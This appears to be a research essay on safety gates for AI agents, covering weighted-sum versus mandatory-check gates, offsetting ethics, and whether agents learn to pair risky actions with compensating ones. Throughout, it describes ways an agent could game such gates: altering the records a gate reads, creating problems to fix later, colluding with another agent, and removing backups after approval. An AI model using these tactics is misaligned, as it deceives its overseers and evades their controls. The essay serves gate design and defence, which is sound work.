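One software vendor's introductory example adds three weighted probabilities and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. An 85% probability that the message asks for someone's password adds only 0.38, so the message isn't quarantined. The largest weight is 0.45, so even certainty about one hazard would not be enough to reach the threshold. The same vendor's more detailed guide checks each hazard separately, so a designer who notices the weakness can easily avoid it.

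Zabolotnii's alternative, the Runtime Assurance Contract, allows an action only if it passes every mandatory check. Among other things, the checks cover the agent's permissions, how fresh its information is, whether its records are complete and whether a human reviewer is available. An unknown result counts as a failure, and a good result on one check can't make up for a failure on another.

To compare the two rules, Zabolotnii created 174 file changes that a coding agent might propose. Half contained a fault, such as a hidden password, a path leading outside the permitted folder or a disabled test, and the other half were harmless counterparts. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the sum let through 80 of the 87 faulty changes. These were 56 of the 63 that it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. The contract let through no faulty changes but rejected two harmless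 ones.

But when Zabolotnii searched for the best settings with the answers known, a weighted sum with a threshold of 0.05 made the same decision as the contract in every case. The paper proves why. Suppose each signal is either 0 or 1, both rules use the same detectors, and each signal appears alone in at least one case. The rules then agree on every case exactly when

$$0 < \tau \le \min_i w_i$$

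The smallest weight in the experiment was 0.25, so with a threshold at or below that, any one signal is enough for a refusal. If the threshold is higher than some weight, a case with only that signal passes the weighted sum but fails the contract. A weighted sum can therefore be as strict as a list of mandatory checks, but only if the designer gives up the trade-offs that distinguish it from such a list.

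The contract got its perfect result only after the author improved a detector and tested it again on the same cases. In the first run, the contract had let through 7 of the 24 changes that needed review. For a fairer test, an AI system from OpenAI wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gate or the earlier results. On these, the contract and the tuned sum let through the same 35 of 79 faulty changes. Some of these were placeholder passwords or faults that the detectors were never meant to catch. Without such cases, 16 of 62 still got through. The rule for combining signals made no difference here because the detectors had missed the faults.

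Zabolotnii calls mandatory checks "non-compensatory". By contrast, a weighted sum lets a message with one grave hazard pass because the other hazards are absent, even if the agent does nothing to compensate. The weights and signals are never negative, so with fixed weights an agent can't lower the sum just by adding an action to its plan. The action must reduce or remove a signal, unless the designer has included a negative term for safeguards.

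Suppose a file change has a path that leads outside the permitted folder (weight 0.45) and contains a password (weight 0.30). The sum is 0.75, so a gate with a threshold of 0.6 refuses the change. If the agent removes the password, the sum falls to 0.45 and the change passes, although its path still leads outside the folder. If the designer had included a term of −0.25 for making a backup, the agent could make one, leave both faults in place and pass at 0.50. Under the contract, the change would be refused in both cases because it would still fail the check on its path.

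The contract does let an agent repair a failed check. In one of Zabolotnii's examples, an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list and the gate stops it. The agent refreshes the list and passes that check, but still needs a clinician's approval. The repair counts only towards the condition it fixed, just as the backup reduced the assessed impact of the deletion but not of the payment. The gate also repeats its checks immediately before the action, and an approval lapses if the reviewed information or the action has changed. A gate that lowers a deletion's assessed impact because of a backup would need the same precautions. Otherwise, the agent could make the backup, get approval based on the lower impact, and remove the backup before deleting the table.

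## When a compensating action removes the risk and when it only lowers the reading

Suppose a gate scores a risky action at +10 and a compensating action at −8. The total is 2 whether the compensating action made the risky action safer, fixed something else, or only lowered the gate's reading. The credit the agent deserves depends on which of these it did.

### Four actions with the same score

Restoration returns the affected thing to its earlier condition, as when an agent deletes a database and then reloads it from a backup. Prevention reduces the same risk before any harm occurs, as when the agent makes and tests that backup before deleting the database. An unrelated improvement makes something else safer, as when the agent backs up a different database. An agent can also change the record without undoing the effect, for instance by creating an empty database under the old name so that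 a scan finds nothing missing.

The table applies these to four invented cases. A network port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections from other machines.

| | Restoration | Prevention | Unrelated improvement | Altered record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | reload the data from a backup | make and test a backup before deleting | back up a different database | create an empty database with the old name |
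| Payment | get the money back | hold the money until the goods arrive | fix an error in the staff calendar | relabel the payment as a refundable deposit |
| Leaked document | impossible once somebody has read it | remove the confidential parts before sharing | restrict access to another folder | relabel the document as public |
| Open port | close the port | accept connections from one known machine only | close a port on an unconnected server | delete the port from the list the gate reads |

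Restoration is often incomplete. Restoring a database from a backup loses whatever people added after the agent made the backup, and people can't use the database until it is restored. A refund depends on the supplier's cooperation. Taking a leaked document offline only prevents further reading. If ten people have read it and a thousand more would have, the agent deserves credit for stopping the thousand. If the document contained a password, changing the password would protect against the ten as well.

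An unrelated improvement may be worth having, but it leaves the risky action as dangerous as before. Altering the record is worse than doing nothing, because it misinforms the operator about a danger that still exists. A trader who hides a loss behind a fictitious trade lowers the reported risk in the same way.

### Two hours with an open port

Suppose an agent opens a port to transfer some files and closes it two hours later. Assume that an intruder has a 0.5% chance of getting in during each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of an intrusion is

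$$1 - 0.995^2 \approx 1\%$$

A gate that compares the computer's settings before and after finds no difference, so it measures an impact of zero. If the agent does this 100 times, the chance of at least one intrusion is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

The measured impact is still zero after every session, so the agent could continue indefinitely without reaching a limit.

Closing the port deserves some credit. If it would otherwise have stayed open for 48 hours, closing it after two cuts the chance of an intrusion from about 21% to 1%. But the remaining 1% comes from the two hours the port was open, and closing it doesn't remove an intruder who got in during that time. A gate that counted hours of exposure would keep those two hours in its total. With a ten-hour limit, it would allow five such sessions, with a combined risk of about 5%.

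If a designer waited and refunded the charge whenever nobody broke in, about 99 sessions in every 100 would be refunded, and the charge would become permanent only after the kind of intrusion the gate was supposed to prevent. Philosophers disagree about whether a risk that never leads to harm can itself be a harm. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, gives the example of Beth, who has a dangerous heart condition but never learns of it or suffers from it. A gate's designer doesn't need to settle that debate, because the gate has to permit or block the action before anyone knows whether an intruder will get in through the port.

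### Other people and failed recoveries

An end-state measure can also miss a change in who bears the harm. If an agent publishes 500 customers' records and takes offline another 500 customers' records that were already public, the number of exposed records stays the same, but the first 500 customers are worse off.

Recovery can also fail when people need it most. Suppose an agent deletes an old database after copying it to a server that uses the same password. On ordinary days, the company can restore the copy 99% of the time. But half of the occasions when it needs the old data follow an attack, and the copy survives only one attack in five, because an attacker who has the password can delete it too. The copy is therefore available only about 60% of the time the company needs it. A gate that used the 99% figure would give the agent far too much credit, much as the ledger in Mohammadi's simulation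 did when one event both triggered the orders and made them harder to recover.

### Barry and Cullity's argument

Moral philosophers have studied pairing a risky action with a compensating one mainly because of carbon offsets. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2022) ask whether someone may take an action that would be too risky on its own if they also take a second action that reduces risk by as much as the first adds. They answer that it depends on how the second action reduces the risk.

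Barry and Cullity's main example is a boat trip that releases 100 units of a toxin into a river. Releasing that much causes, on average, one extra cancer death in the town downstream. While boating, the boater runs a device that extracts 100 units of the toxin. They judge that this pair of actions is permissible, although the boat trip alone would not be.

Their later reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, explains the reasoning. It starts from the premise that an action's risk depends on its prospect, meaning its possible outcomes, the harm in each and their probabilities, based on the evidence the person could reasonably be expected to have. An action that leaves everybody's prospect unchanged therefore imposes no risk, even if it changes who suffers. Suppose a lottery will pick one person to suffer a harm, and someone shakes the bag just before the draw.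 The shake probably changes who loses, but it doesn't change anyone's chance of losing. Similarly, the boater may change which molecules reach which person, but nobody's chance of getting cancer rises. Assessed together, the boating and the extraction impose no risk.

The argument needs a rule about which risk reductions count, since some clearly shouldn't. Barry and Cullity call their rule the Principle of Aggregate Risk-Imposition. According to Berkey's *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (2024), it says that the pair of actions must not impose an excessive risk relative to any of several baselines. The standard baseline is the risk people would face if the boater took neither action. The moralized baseline includes any reduction the boater already had a duty to make. The attributional baseline removes any risk that the boater stopped somebody else from imposing. A fourth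 baseline combines these three.

Two further cases show why one baseline isn't enough. In one, the town pays the boater to extract 100 units of toxin from the river, and the boater then releases 100 units on a pleasure trip. In the other, the boater pays a neighbour, Ned, to cancel a trip that would have released 100 units, and goes boating instead. The table gives the extra toxin in the river under each comparison.

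| What the boater does | Standard baseline | Moralized baseline | Attributional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats and extracts 100 units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boats after the town pays for the extraction | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Boats after paying Ned to stay at home | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Barry and Cullity conclude that removing the toxin can make the boat trip permissible, but not if that removal was already owed to the town. Paying Ned can't make the trip permissible either. Likewise, they conclude that removing greenhouse gas from the atmosphere can offset a flight, but paying other people to emit less generally can't. Their conclusion covers only complaints about imposing risk, and they accept that a person who emits and offsets may still be open to other moral criticism.

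### Objections to the argument

*Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects the idea that emitting and offsetting is morally the same as not emitting. It points out that, on this view, an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without guilt by paying about $210. Barry and Cullity's claim about risk is narrower, because an action that adds no risk can still be wrong for another reason.

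Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, argues against the narrower position by imagining a gun that fires normal bullets but also has a switch that dissolves bullets already fired by other people. Someone shoots recklessly into a crowd to see how the gun works and leaves the switch on long enough to save one person for each person the shooter kills. Hill argues that if Barry and Cullity's test permits the boat trip, it permits the shooting too, because neither person was paid to help and neither stopped anyone else from acting. The shooting is plainly wrong, so Hill concludes that the boat trip is wrong too. Both people take a serious risk for a trivial pleasure they could easily have had safely, and both should have flipped the life-saving switch anyway.

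This objection is strongest when the compensating action takes almost no effort. If extracting the toxin took a lot of effort, it would be harder to say that the boater already had a duty to do it. Software agents can often compensate with little effort. For example, an agent can remove an old public link with one call, and by Hill's reasoning it should do so whether or not it wants to deploy a program afterwards.

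Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk That You Will Kill Them*, instead distinguishes inflicting a harm from merely raising the risk of a harm that one would not inflict oneself. Offsetting prevents a wrong only in the second case. If Annie releases toxin into a lake and later filters out the same amount, but Ben drinks some of the toxin she released, Byrne says that she has still poisoned and wronged him. In the risk-raising case, a gunman is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, with four bullets in an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers but also steals a bullet. Ben's chance of dying is still one in two, and if the gunman kills him, Annie hasn't wronged him.

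Byrne's distinction is about what Annie owes Ben after he has been harmed, whereas a gate has to act beforehand, on probabilities. A gate could therefore accept a compensating action as lowering the risk, and the company running the agent could still owe something to a customer whose data the agent leaked.

Berkey argues that the attributional baseline can rule out the safest choice. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin. The boater can extract 100 units for $100, or pay Ned $50 to stay at home. If the boater only extracts, Ned goes boating too and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If the boater only pays Ned, the result is also 1,100. If the boater pays Ned $50 and spends another $50 extracting 50 units, the total is 1,050. Barry and Cullity's test permits extraction alone and rejects the combined plan, although the combined plan costs the same and is better for the town.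 Berkey would instead require the boater to spend at least as much as full extraction would cost, in whatever way reduces the total risk most.

For agents, this would mean giving some credit for stopping another agent's risky action. Two agents working together could easily exploit that credit, because one could propose a dangerous action solely so that the other could stop it. Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, notes a similar difficulty with paying people not to buy meat. They may have planned to buy it only because they expected to be paid not to.

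### Is it the same risk?

Deigan's examples use a machine that will soon give an innocent person an electric shock. The more weight on a scale, the more painful the shock. If a bystander adds a one-pound red weight and removes a one-pound blue one, the victim has no complaint. But if the bystander prevents the shock and then gives the victim an equally painful one, the bystander has replaced one harm with another, which Deigan considers wrong.

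Deigan counts a reduction as offsetting only if the harm was already coming, its severity depends on some quantity, and the person lowers that quantity, before the harm occurs, by at least as much as they raise it. They don't have to remove the same thing they added. Similarly, an agent that opens one port might compensate by closing another on the same server, if intruders could reach the same data equally easily through both. Closing a port on an unconnected server would not qualify. If the server had no open ports to begin with, opening one would create a new risk, with no existing risk to reduce in exchange.

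The gate must also avoid counting one reduction twice. If the bystander adds two one-pound weights and removes one, the removal seems to offset each addition taken alone, but the scale is still a pound heavier. Deigan therefore compares a person's total additions with their total reductions for each harm. He would also treat different aspects of a harm separately, so that nobody may lengthen a shock in exchange for weakening it unless the victim consents. Mohammadi's budget similarly allows separate charges for money, lost data, availability and legal exposure when these have no common unit.

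Money is the easiest case. Byrne points out that the units of an electronic balance are interchangeable, so a $1,000 deposit and a $1,000 withdrawal leave nothing to complain about. If a limit protects only a company's bank balance, a $500 saving on one bill can make up for an unnecessary $500 payment. If the limit is also meant to stop payments to fraudsters, the saving doesn't make up for paying one.

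### Are they the same people?

Barry and Cullity illustrate the problem with Greg, who releases toxin into one river and removes the same amount from another. The total amount of toxin is unchanged, but people on the first river are more likely to get sick, and Greg can't easily justify this added risk by pointing to the benefit for people on the second.

Stefánsson objected that carbon offsetting resembles Greg's boating, because the people who benefit from an offset may not be those whom the emissions harm. Barry and Cullity answer that nobody can say in advance who these people will be. Because the atmosphere mixes the gas and the weather is chaotic, a large enough offset made at the right time leaves no identifiable person more likely to suffer. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues more modestly that an offset which protects only some of the people at risk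 still meets duties owed to them, and that this gives a stronger reason to offset than there is to give the money to a more effective charity.

Barry and Cullity's answer depends on not knowing who would be affected, but a gate often has access to that information. If an agent is about to expose records in a customer database, the database lists the people at risk, so the gate can check whether a proposed safeguard protects them. For an open port on a server that many customers share, this check may be impossible, but it matters less because the safeguard would protect everyone on the server.

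### Was it in time?

In another of Byrne's cases, two gunmen play Russian roulette with Ben on the same day, each with four bullets in an eight-chamber revolver. Annie steals two of the first gunman's bullets, and Ben survives. Later she gives the second gunman a six-chamber revolver, and he kills Ben. As of that morning, Ben's chance of dying was three in four with or without Annie's two interventions. But the first danger was over by the time she swapped the second revolver, so the swap raised his remaining risk from one in two to two in three. Byrne says that the swap wronged Ben.

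Byrne concludes that the increase in risk and the reduction that offsets it must both come before either risk has played out. He compares this to a charity shop with an honesty box. Someone who puts in $10 and takes a $10 dress on the same visit has bought it, but someone who puts in $10 on Monday and takes a dress on Friday without paying has made a donation and then stolen a dress. This counts against letting an agent store credit for past reductions in risk, because protecting a server during an attack last week doesn't make it any safer to open a port today.

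*Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) argues that a delay between emitting and offsetting can also increase the risk. Barry and Cullity accept that there is a delay but estimate that its effect is small. They start from the philosopher John Broome's figure that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. This assumes that the gas stays in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years. If offsets take effect a year late on average, about a thousandth of the harm remains, or roughly four hours of life.

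With the open port, all the danger comes in the two hours before the agent closes it, so the delay accounts for the whole risk instead of a thousandth of it. The gate can credit the agent for closing the port early, but only for the hours of exposure this prevents.

### Would it have happened anyway?

If an automatic process will close the port at 11:00 and the agent closes it at 10:59, the agent prevents only one minute of exposure. A gate that compares the open port with the closed one would credit the agent with far more, so the comparison needs to be with what would have happened without the agent's action.

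That comparison still isn't enough if the agent already had a duty to act. If its operator has told it to close the port and no automatic process exists, the port might stay open for days if the agent did nothing. Closing it prevents a real risk, but the agent shouldn't be able to use the credit to get another risky action approved, just as the boater couldn't use the extraction that the town had paid for. The gate could check whether the agent's instructions already required the action.

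An agent might also create a problem in order to fix it later. It could publish an unneeded link while it has plenty of headroom, then remove the link when it wants to deploy a program. Together, the two actions reduce no risk compared with inaction, because the link would not have existed without the agent. If the gate assesses the removal separately and credits it, the deployment may pass even though it is as dangerous as before.

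## Whether agents learn to pair risky and compensating actions

A non-exhaustive search found no experiment in which an AI agent could get a risky action through a gate by taking a compensating one. Any answer about whether agents learn to pair the two is therefore an inference from research on related questions: how learning algorithms respond when an external check changes their actions, how models behave after training under a limit on average harm, and what language-model agents do after a refusal.

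### What pairing requires

An agent has a reason to pair actions, and a way to discover that reason, if five conditions hold:

1. The gate gives credit for reductions in measured impact.
2. The agent has compensating actions available.
3. Pairing earns the agent more than a safer way of doing the task.
4. The agent knows the gate's rule or gets useful feedback from refusals.
5. Training or planning favours whatever gets through the gate.

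Few gates in use today give credit for reducing risk. Most check one call at a time, and the totals in the framework by Du and colleagues only rise. Totals that can also fall appear mainly in proposals such as Mohammadi's ledger. But a gate can give credit without keeping a total, by scoring a deletion as less risky when a backup exists.

Software agents can often take compensating actions, such as making a backup, closing a port or removing an old link, but a gate may block these too. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. The guardrail allows a proposed action, blocks it as unsafe, or blocks it as unrelated to the user's instruction. If the user had asked for a program to be deployed, the guardrail would presumably block the removal of an old public link as unrelated, but would be less likely to block a backup of a table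 that the agent was about to delete. A relevance check might therefore stop unrelated improvements, which should not count as offsetting the risky action, and still allow real safeguards. It would also stop some clean-up that the operator would welcome.

An agent could start pairing risky actions with compensating ones in three ways. It could train with the gate in place, so that pairs that pass earn reward. It could try a compensating action after the gate refuses a risky one during a task. Or it could know the rule in advance and plan the pair before proposing either action.

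### When pairing is the best plan

The condition that pairing must earn more reward than a safer route can be stated precisely. *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (Kumar and Kleinberg, 2022) studies an agent that chooses one of several actions in each round. Every action earns some reward and changes a budget. In earlier versions of the problem the budget could only shrink, but here an action may refill it. If the budget stands for headroom, an action that refills it is a compensating action.

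Let $p_x$ be the share of rounds in which the agent takes action $x$, $r_x$ the action's average reward, and $d_x$ the average change it makes to the budget, which is negative if the action uses the budget up. With a starting budget of $B$ and $T$ rounds, no agent can earn more per round on average than the solution of

$$\max_p \sum_x p_x r_x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x p_x d_x \ge -\frac{B}{T}$$

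Kumar and Kleinberg prove that, with one budget and enough rounds, the best mix of actions takes one of three forms. The agent uses a single action that refills the budget, alternates between an action that drains the budget and doing nothing, which also refills it a little in their model, or alternates between a draining action and a refilling one. The third form is pairing, and its refilling action need not earn any reward.

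Suppose that deploying a program earns 1 point and uses 0.8 units of headroom, clean-up earns nothing and restores 0.4, and waiting earns nothing and restores 0.1. (These numbers are invented, as are those in this section's other unsourced examples.) Over a long run, the starting budget hardly matters. An agent that waits for headroom needs eight rounds of waiting for each deployment, so it earns 1/9 of a point per round. An agent that cleans up needs only two rounds of clean-up for each deployment, so it earns 1/3. Under the best plan, the agent therefore spends two-thirds of its rounds on clean-up, which itself earns nothing. If a safe job that used no headroom earned more than 1/3 of a point per round, the agent would do better to take only that job.

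Kumar and Kleinberg give a rule for an agent that knows these averages. The agent takes the draining action while its budget is above a reserve and refills the budget when it falls below. The reserve is proportional to $\log(T - t)$ in round $t$, so it shrinks as the end approaches and the agent finishes with little budget unused. Under a gate, such an agent would clean up regularly for most of its run and stop shortly before the end, when it would have no use for more headroom.

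They also give an algorithm for an agent that must learn the averages by trying the actions. Its total shortfall from the upper bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round approaches zero. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) points out that these results also cover limits that, like a gate's, must hold in every round. In that version the budget starts at zero and gains a fixed allowance each round, so the agent can build up headroom by choosing actions that use less than the allowance.

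An agent can therefore, in principle, learn to pair risky and compensating actions. But Kumar and Kleinberg designed their algorithm for a budget that actions can refill, and a general-purpose agent would first have to discover that its actions can do this. Their model also lets the same action refill the budget by the same average amount every time, and it sets no limit on how much budget can build up. A real agent runs out of old links to remove, and a gate whose total can't fall below zero would limit how much credit the agent could store.

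### Training with the gate in place

Langlois and Everitt provide the most direct theory of how an agent learns under an outside check. They extend the usual Markov decision process by adding a function

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ is the one carried out when the agent has policy $\pi$ and the world is in state $s$. Without any check, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability with which the policy itself picks $a$. A simple gate that forbids some actions gives those actions a probability of zero and scales up the rest. The function can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act.

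They distinguish two ways an agent might respond. Under what they call an adversarial state incentive, the agent steers the world towards states in which the check constrains it less. Cleaning up now so that tomorrow's deployment fits within the limit would be an example. Under an adversarial policy incentive, the agent changes its current action, or the policy itself, to avoid triggering the check, as it would by putting a backup and a deletion into one script. The word "adversarial" covers harmless cases too, since a real safeguard also changes how much the gate allows.

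Of the algorithms they compare, Q-learning and Sarsa estimate the value of each step from what might come next. Q-learning assumes that the agent will carry out the best next action, while Sarsa uses an actual next action. When a check can change actions, virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy picked, and empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and move towards those that get the most total reward, without estimating the value of individual steps.

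The earlier pair of actions shows how these differences affect pairing. Action A earns 50 points and measures +14, while B takes 3 points' worth of effort and measures −8. The gate applies a limit of 10 to a running net total. At step 1 the agent can take B or wait, and at step 2 it proposes A. The gate refuses A unless B came first, but in training it rarely lets A through by mistake, so the agent can learn that A earns 50 points.

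| Algorithm | Estimated value of waiting | Estimated value of B | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 50 | 47 | waits, and the gate refuses A |
| Virtual Sarsa | 50 | 47 | waits, and the gate refuses A |
| Empirical Sarsa | about 0 | 47 | takes B, then A |
| Evolution strategies | about 0 | 47 | takes B, then A |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa keep estimating values as if the agent could carry out A without B, however often the gate stops it. Empirical Sarsa learns that waiting leads to a refusal, so it prepares one step before the gate. These conclusions follow from the update rules; Langlois and Everitt did not test this case.

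A designer can't rely on Q-learning to ignore a gate that blocks an action every time. The proof that Q-learning ignores outside changes assumes that the agent repeatedly sees every action carried out in every state. If the gate never makes a mistake, the agent never sees A carried out without B. If the agent's estimates start at zero, it then values waiting at 0 and B at 47, so it learns to pair A with B.

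Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on several small problems. In one, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and can drink whisky on the way. The whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of the agent's own. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink it because they valued each position as though the agent would stay in control. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid it. In two other simulated worlds, only the two algorithms that adapted to a supervisor, rather than ignoring it, learned to escape its control.

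Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make a model more likely to repeat outputs that led to high reward. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a single problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. An outside process favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always picked the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored the outside process nor adapted to it successfully, and Langlois and Everitt left its general behaviour to future work.

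This gap in the theory may matter less for language-model agents. Such an agent usually trains on the text it wrote, including any refused call, and receives the refusal as the tool's reply. The refusal is then part of its environment, so the agent can learn from it just as it can from any other failed call.

Training can reinforce a pair only if the agent tries it, though. If a model removes an unrelated link before a risky action in one run out of 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that the pair never occurs in 100 training runs of such tasks. A backup before a deletion would occur far more often, because models learn from what programmers write, and programmers already work that way. Training with a gate therefore seems more likely at first to produce sensible safeguards than trades between unrelated actions.

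### Training under a limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning often limits the average harm over many episodes, so good episodes can make up for bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that can go left, which earns 1 point and causes 1 unit of damage, or go right, which does neither. If the damage may never exceed 5 in any episode, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If the damage may not exceed 5 on average, the best policy is to go left with probability 5/6 each time until it first goes right.

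Both policies earn 5 points and cause 5 units of damage on average. Under the average limit, however, one episode in six causes no damage, and the share that exceeds 5 is

$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 33\%$$

The harmless episodes leave room for the harmful ones, but the agent doesn't plan them for that purpose, because it follows the same randomized rule in every episode.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for this pattern in simulated robots that navigated among hazards with a budget of 25 safety violations per episode. Across the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine, the average over all episodes also exceeded the budget, so the harmless episodes had not made up for the harmful ones. The robot in the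 remaining combination averaged 19 violations overall and 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. It also achieved little, with a reward of 2.9 when the best robots on the same task earned about 25.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to control the worst episodes directly. One method showed the robot how much of its budget remained and penalised it after the budget ran out. As the researchers tightened the constraints, the robots largely stopped doing the task and their rewards fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still averaged more than about 130 violations. In other tasks, where robots had to run under a speed limit, several methods kept the worst episodes within the budget and the rewards high. The researchers suggest that control works when a robot can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Violations could never be negative in these tasks, so the robots had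 no compensating action to find.

A similar comparison exists for language models. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a problem they call "safety compensation". A separate model gives each response a cost, and a response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. Safe responses can have large negative costs, so a response at −10 more than makes up for one at +5 when the limit applies to the average. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost $C$ with

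$$\max(C,\ 0)$$

RePO counts a safe response as zero, so it can't offset an unsafe one. Safe RLHF, an existing method, limits the average instead. The difference is close to that between gross and net accounting. Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small models.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
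| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below the limit of zero, yet the cost model rated almost a quarter of its responses unsafe. Another experiment began with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

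This was the closest result the search found to a test of net against gross accounting, and it suggests that net accounting leaves more unsafe behaviour in place. But the Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF came from other researchers, so its training may have differed in other ways. The cost model that rated the responses had also guided the training, although GPT-4's ratings favoured RePO too.

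This result does not show pairing, which requires the agent to choose the compensating action because it makes the risky one possible. Each response answers a separate prompt, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a model made one answer extra safe so that it could give an unsafe one elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that the training method puts less weight on safety once the average is within the limit.

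Theorists also distinguish between totals in which good and bad episodes cancel and totals that count only the excess over the limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) notes that a guarantee about the excess also covers the cancelling total, but not the reverse. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* later gave the first proof that an algorithm of a common type, which adjusts penalty weights as it learns, can shrink the average excess per episode towards zero. Designers who train agents under a limit therefore have an alternative to net accounting that is supported by theory as well as by Peng's experiments.

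### After a refusal

An agent that never trained with a gate can still react to one, and how well it does so depends partly on the information the gate returns. In *AgentVisor* (2026), the system returns the name of the broken rule, the reason for the refusal, the conditions a new call must meet and the objective the agent may still pursue. In *Environment Steering* (2026), the message also specifies which data the agent should use to build the new call. In the paper's example, an agent is about to disclose the wrong person's social security number. The gate returns a message that allows the agent to disclose only the requested patient's number, which steers it to rebuild its answer from that patient's record.

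Messages like these direct the agent to change the refused call. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) prompts the agent either to stop and explain why it can't comply, or to propose a new call that serves the user's legitimate goal. The guardrail then checks the new call. An agent could propose a backup as its new call and return to the deletion later, but the prompt doesn't include this option. *OSGuard* also limits the number of revised proposals, which leaves an agent few chances to discover such a pair by trial and error.

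After a refusal, the system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* draws another action from the model, so a compensating action might come up by chance even if the agent doesn't understand the refusal.

The results of such feedback vary widely. *AgentVisor* reports that a single correction redirected the agent to a safe action that still served the task in the vast majority of cases. *LEANGUARD* (2026) found much lower rates when it tested five models under a gate that blocks calls with unmet requirements. The agents later met the requirement and got the call through for 5.5% of denied actions (34 recoveries) when the gate simply denied the call, and for 9.1% (48 recoveries) when it also gave feedback. The difference may arise because *AgentVisor* deals with instructions planted by an attacker, so the agent can usually return to the user's request, while in *LEANGUARD* the agent has to supply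 something that is missing, which it can't always do.

The recoveries in *LEANGUARD* resemble pairing in that an agent looks up the user or obtains confirmation, and the call that the gate had blocked then passes. But each requirement applies to a particular call, so an unrelated beneficial action wouldn't satisfy it. The experiment shows that some agents take an extra step to get a call approved when the gate specifies the step. It doesn't test whether they would search for an unspecified step or take one unrelated to the call.

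Many agents repeated calls that had been refused, and an agent that does this will not discover that a compensating action would have helped. When denials came without feedback, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. Feedback reduced this to 1.4, and across all five models the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) likewise reports that small language-model agents repeat a call they have just seen fail. Larger models may do better. Qwen3.8-27B, the larger of the two Qwen models, made 3 recoveries without feedback and 10 with it.

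Agents may also drop the refused action without losing anything. In an example from Du and colleagues, a planted instruction induces an agent to try to email a document to an outsider. The monitor blocks the email, and the agent abandons it and finishes the user's task. Designers want this behaviour, but the example doesn't show how an agent would respond if the task required the refused action.

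### Planning from a stated rule

An agent that knows the rule can work out the pairing without being trained or refused first. In Turner and colleagues' Offset world, planning agents with an inaction baseline worked out in advance that putting the vase back would spare them further penalties. Kumar and Kleinberg's reserve rule is also designed for an agent that knows what each action earns and restores. A language model that reads that the limit is 10, that A measures +14 and that B measures −8 should easily work out that B has to come first.

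It is less certain that a model would look for B without being asked. The evidence on how language models respond to stated limits mostly shows them doing less. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing a game similar to poker generally took fewer risks as the researchers raised the level of risk in the game. Most also entered fewer uncertain hands when they had few chips left, even though the game had not changed. Lamb's coding agents, which could see how many steps they had left, fitted more work into each step when the step budget was tight. The models in these studies could not take some other action to restore what they had used, so the results don't show whether they would do so if they could.

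Whether agents learn to pair actions may depend as much on the rule's wording as on its arithmetic. If an operator tells an agent that reducing risk earns headroom, the agent can reasonably take this as an invitation to reduce risk before a risky action. Pairing would then be following the operator's instructions, but it would still be a problem if the gate gave credit for reductions unrelated to the risky action.

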